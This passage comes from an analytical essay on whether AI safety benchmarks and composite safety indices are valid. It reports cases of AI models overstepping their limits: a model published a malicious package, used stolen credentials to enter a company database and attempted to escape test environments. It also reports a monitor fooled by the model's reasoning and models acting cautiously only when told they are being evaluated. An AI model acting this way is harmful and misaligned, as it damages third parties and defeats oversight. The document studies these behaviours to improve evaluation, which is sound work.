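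The three-factor result has the same weakness, even though it is based on several scoring methods. The two benchmarks in the contextual harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight that score answers by string matching. The four in the refusal strictness factor all use language models as judges, and the two in the truthfulness factor use other kinds of trained scorer. The factors therefore match the scoring methods exactly. With only eight benchmarks this could be a coincidence, but the data can't show whether the factors reflect three abilities or three ways of grading.

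The choice of models also affects how strongly the scores correlate. Petrova and Burden's sample ranges from Mistral Large 3, which averaged 2.92 out of 5, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which averaged 4.66. Heavy investment in safety training tends to raise many of a developer's scores at once, which produces a general factor across developers. That source of correlation is mostly missing among OpenAI's models, which share a developer and probably much of their training.

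Even when there is a general factor, the best model overall can still trail others on some dimensions. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks, and none came first on more than two dimensions. Overall scores were within about 13 percentage points of each other, so small differences on one test could easily change the overall ranking.

Even a single benchmark may combine several properties. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench questions, hiding a fifth of the answers and predicting them from the rest. Using three dimensions gave an error of 0.258, clearly better than the 0.322 of the best one-dimensional model. The three dimensions were direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. A model's willingness to reproduce copyrighted text such as song lyrics therefore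 seems to be a poor guide to its willingness to explain a cyberattack.

Jagadeesh and colleagues have a stronger kind of evidence for a common cause, because they changed the training. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained using the same amount of computing power, it did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three, and it averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the new data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. This is decent evidence that some behaviours share causes inside a model, but weaker evidence for a single score, because training could improve results on most tests and still leave a serious failure on one.

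The components of a formative index can be weakly correlated, but its total then cannot be read as a measure of a single underlying "safety" property of the model.

### Whether the ranking survives different tests

Suppose an assessor has ranked some models and then picks different tests of the same general sort. The generalizability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in the average scores reflects lasting differences between the models:

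*G* = *σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × set-up)/*nₛ* + *σ*²(model × test)/*nₜ* + *σ*²(rest)/(*nₛnₜ*)]

Here *nₛ* is the number of set-ups and *nₜ* the number of tests. The model × test term is large when the models' ranking changes from one test to the next. A value of 1 means that new tests and set-ups would leave the models' relative positions unchanged, and 0 means that the current scores contain no information about lasting differences between models.

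In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several copies. This splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-flattering answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

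Gringras calculated a *G* of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The score was supposed to detect lasting differences between models, which had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The error from the choice of tests and set-ups was larger, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Using 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise *G* to an estimated 0.51.

Gringras correctly concludes that the data do not support basing a deployment decision on a single composite score. But the result doesn't show that composite scores are unreliable either, because a *G* of 0.879 would be very good. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation included only five models (the sixth had no results on flattery). The estimate also depends heavily on the data and method. It is 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a different statistical method,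 and 0 if the answers Gringras excluded are put back.

Deciding whether to deploy a model is also harder than ranking models. *G* doesn't account for the difficulty of the tests, because a hard test lowers every model's score without changing the order. But difficulty does affect whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark. In Gringras's data, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of model only 1.5%. A pass mark of 80 therefore means little unless every model takes the same tests.

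### Scores that repeat capability

A safety score can also be reliable because it measures something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a simple check for whether that something is general capability:

1. Run a group of models on ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 12, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Take the first principal component as each model's capability score. For their chat models it explained about 71% of the variance.
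3. Calculate the rank correlation between capability and the safety score, with higher values meaning safer.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities was considered low if it was below 0.40. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about that strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test.

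| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (answers that people prefer) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (bias) | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI (unethical conduct in games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | −0.67 |

A developer could raise the first three scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. Their results suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more vulnerable to it than tests of conduct, though they advise measuring the correlation instead of guessing.

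The check is still useful, but later research shows that its result depends on which score is used and how many models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a version of the check to R-Judge, which asks a model whether the recorded actions of an AI agent were unsafe. R-Judge's main score correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16 with the same test, although both scores come from the same answers. This second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more.

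Other recent results are just as mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular capability rating. Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor correlates with capability at 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of its variance. Random error in either measure would also lower the correlation, so the other 48% isn't all alignment.

A valid safety score could also correlate highly with capability, because the developers with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Comparing models of equal capability would help, as would comparing two versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. Jagadeesh and colleagues came close to the first comparison by keeping computing power equal. The correlation check also fails for any index that deducts points for capability, such as the adjustable version of the Systemic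 Risk Index. The deduction lowers the correlation whatever the tests measure, so the builder has to run the check on the score before the deduction.

### A study of all three kinds of evidence

None of these studies includes findings from inside a model or data on company practices, so they can't show whether probes, behavioural tests and governance scores agree.

A design from psychology, the multitrait–multimethod study, could test the first two together. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods. Desai and colleagues adapted it for benchmarks. For AI safety, the properties might be deception and recklessness, each measured by a behavioural test and by a probe. If the deception test correlated with the deception probe at 0.6 and with the recklessness test at 0.3, the two deception measures would seem to reflect something in common. If the figures were reversed, the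 scores would mostly reflect the method. Such a study would show whether a split result like A's is common or unusual. It would need a few dozen models whose internals researchers can inspect, and some altered models with known faults.

Governance evidence needs a separate test, because ten models from one company share one governance record and count as one case. Researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between governance scores and harm, so a trial inside companies seems more practical. Researchers could randomly choose which projects get an extra safeguard first, such as a second reviewer for AI-written code. They could then plant faults in all the projects and compare how many each group catches.

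The last step would be to fix the formula for the combined score, apply it to new models and wait to see what harm they cause. The score should predict that harm better than the behavioural tests alone, and better than capability. If it didn't, the probes and policies might still help someone investigate a model, but the builder would have no evidence for the formula's weights.

### Incidents as a check on scores

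Existing studies mostly show that one test can predict another. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks and a test of whether models answer forbidden requests. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is not evidence about harm in the world.

In 2026, models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests, and these incidents allow a more direct comparison. Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

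The tests before release did not predict this. Mythos 5 scored about as well as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with a small decline that was within the usual variation between training runs. One likely reason is that the tests did not resemble the situation. The incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed use isolated single-turn exchanges.

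Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models:

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave a closed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

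Mythos 5 stands out clearly on the first test, but Anthropic designed that test after the event. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, has one of the lower rates. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Eight models are too few to prove much, and Anthropic is wary of using these tests to rank models. In a third simulation, based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, all eight models scored 0%, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

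The other two kinds of evidence would not have done much better. Anthropic's later analysis of Mythos 5's activations only weakly suggested that the model's statements about being in a simulation did not match its internal state. A governance checklist would have given Anthropic credit for monitoring, but one of the company's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

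Anthropic also came first in both the Future of Life Institute's index and the Systemic Risk Index. It would be a mistake to conclude from its four incidents that the indices have the order wrong. The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly

reported incidents = opportunities × rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Suppose, in the invented example, that A has 10 real incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes all the ones it detects. B has 40, detects 10% and publishes half of those. The public record shows eight incidents for A and two for B, so B looks safer even though its models caused four times as many incidents.

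How many incidents a company finds depends heavily on how hard it looks. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. A larger search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Someone checking safety scores against public reports would have counted three of these incidents at Anthropic in August and four in September, even though the fourth had happened in January.

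To compare companies fairly, outsiders would need to search a random sample of each company's transcripts, using the same definition of an incident and recording how many chances the models had to cause one. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, is a step in that direction, but it covers only one company.

### When developers aim for the score

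Publishing a score gives developers a reason to raise it in the cheapest way they can find. Goodhart's law is the usual name for what follows: once people treat a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a score is the sum of real safety, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and unrelated effects with a standard deviation of 5. The score correlates with real safety at

10 / √(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.89

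If some developers learn to inflate their scores and others don't, the part of the score unrelated to safety might grow to 20 points. The correlation would then fall to 0.45, even if no model has become less safe.

A combined score gives developers more ways to raise their result without necessarily making their models safer. Developer B could publish policies for its four unknown practices, which would raise its governance score from 50 to 90 and its equal-weight average from 69.7 to 83.0, well above A's 72.0. Its model would take harmful actions at the same rate as before. Developer A could train its model until the probe no longer detected deception. That might remove the deception, or it might only remove the pattern that the probe detects.

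The clearest case of selective reporting on an AI leaderboard is still Meta's private testing of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. For safety rankings, there is better evidence that someone could cheat than that anyone has. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a European Commission review that lists gaming and misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. Wang and colleagues give a concrete example. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

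F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.690

This score beats those of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Balanced accuracy fixes the problem, because the same program then scores only 0.5. Similarly, refusal tests can pair harmful requests with harmless ones so that a model that refuses everything doesn't score well.

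Scores can also become uninformative when nearly every model does well. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of the four sets of refusal questions they examined in HELM Safety, a public suite of benchmarks. Models may really have become better at refusing, or developers may have trained on similar questions. Either would produce the same scores, which no longer separate one model from another.

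Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ways to detect models that behave differently when tested. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. One check flags improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. It caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious only some of the time, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to 94–97%.

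The first check wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, so a flag on selective caution has a likelihood ratio of about 9, which is enough to justify a closer look. However, the models in this experiment were only following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide the difference might be much harder to catch.

A third check compares a model's answers with stored answers from the version tested earlier. It correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An assessor could use it to find out whether the product on sale is the model that earned the score. Selling a different model is a simple form of cheating that an index could otherwise miss.

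Keeping some questions secret is the other obvious protection, and it has become easier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on several benchmarks from about ten questions, choosing each question based on the model's previous answers. An assessor with a large private collection could therefore use only a few questions to test each model. The assessor would still need to replace those questions, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record everything it is asked.

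Secret test questions can't cover situations nobody has thought of. Anthropic has now added its three simulations to its standard pre-release tests, and it is expanding training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. Both are sensible responses to the incidents, but they will make good results on those simulations weaker evidence of how a model will behave in the next unfamiliar situation, unless outside testers keep some scenarios the developer hasn't seen.
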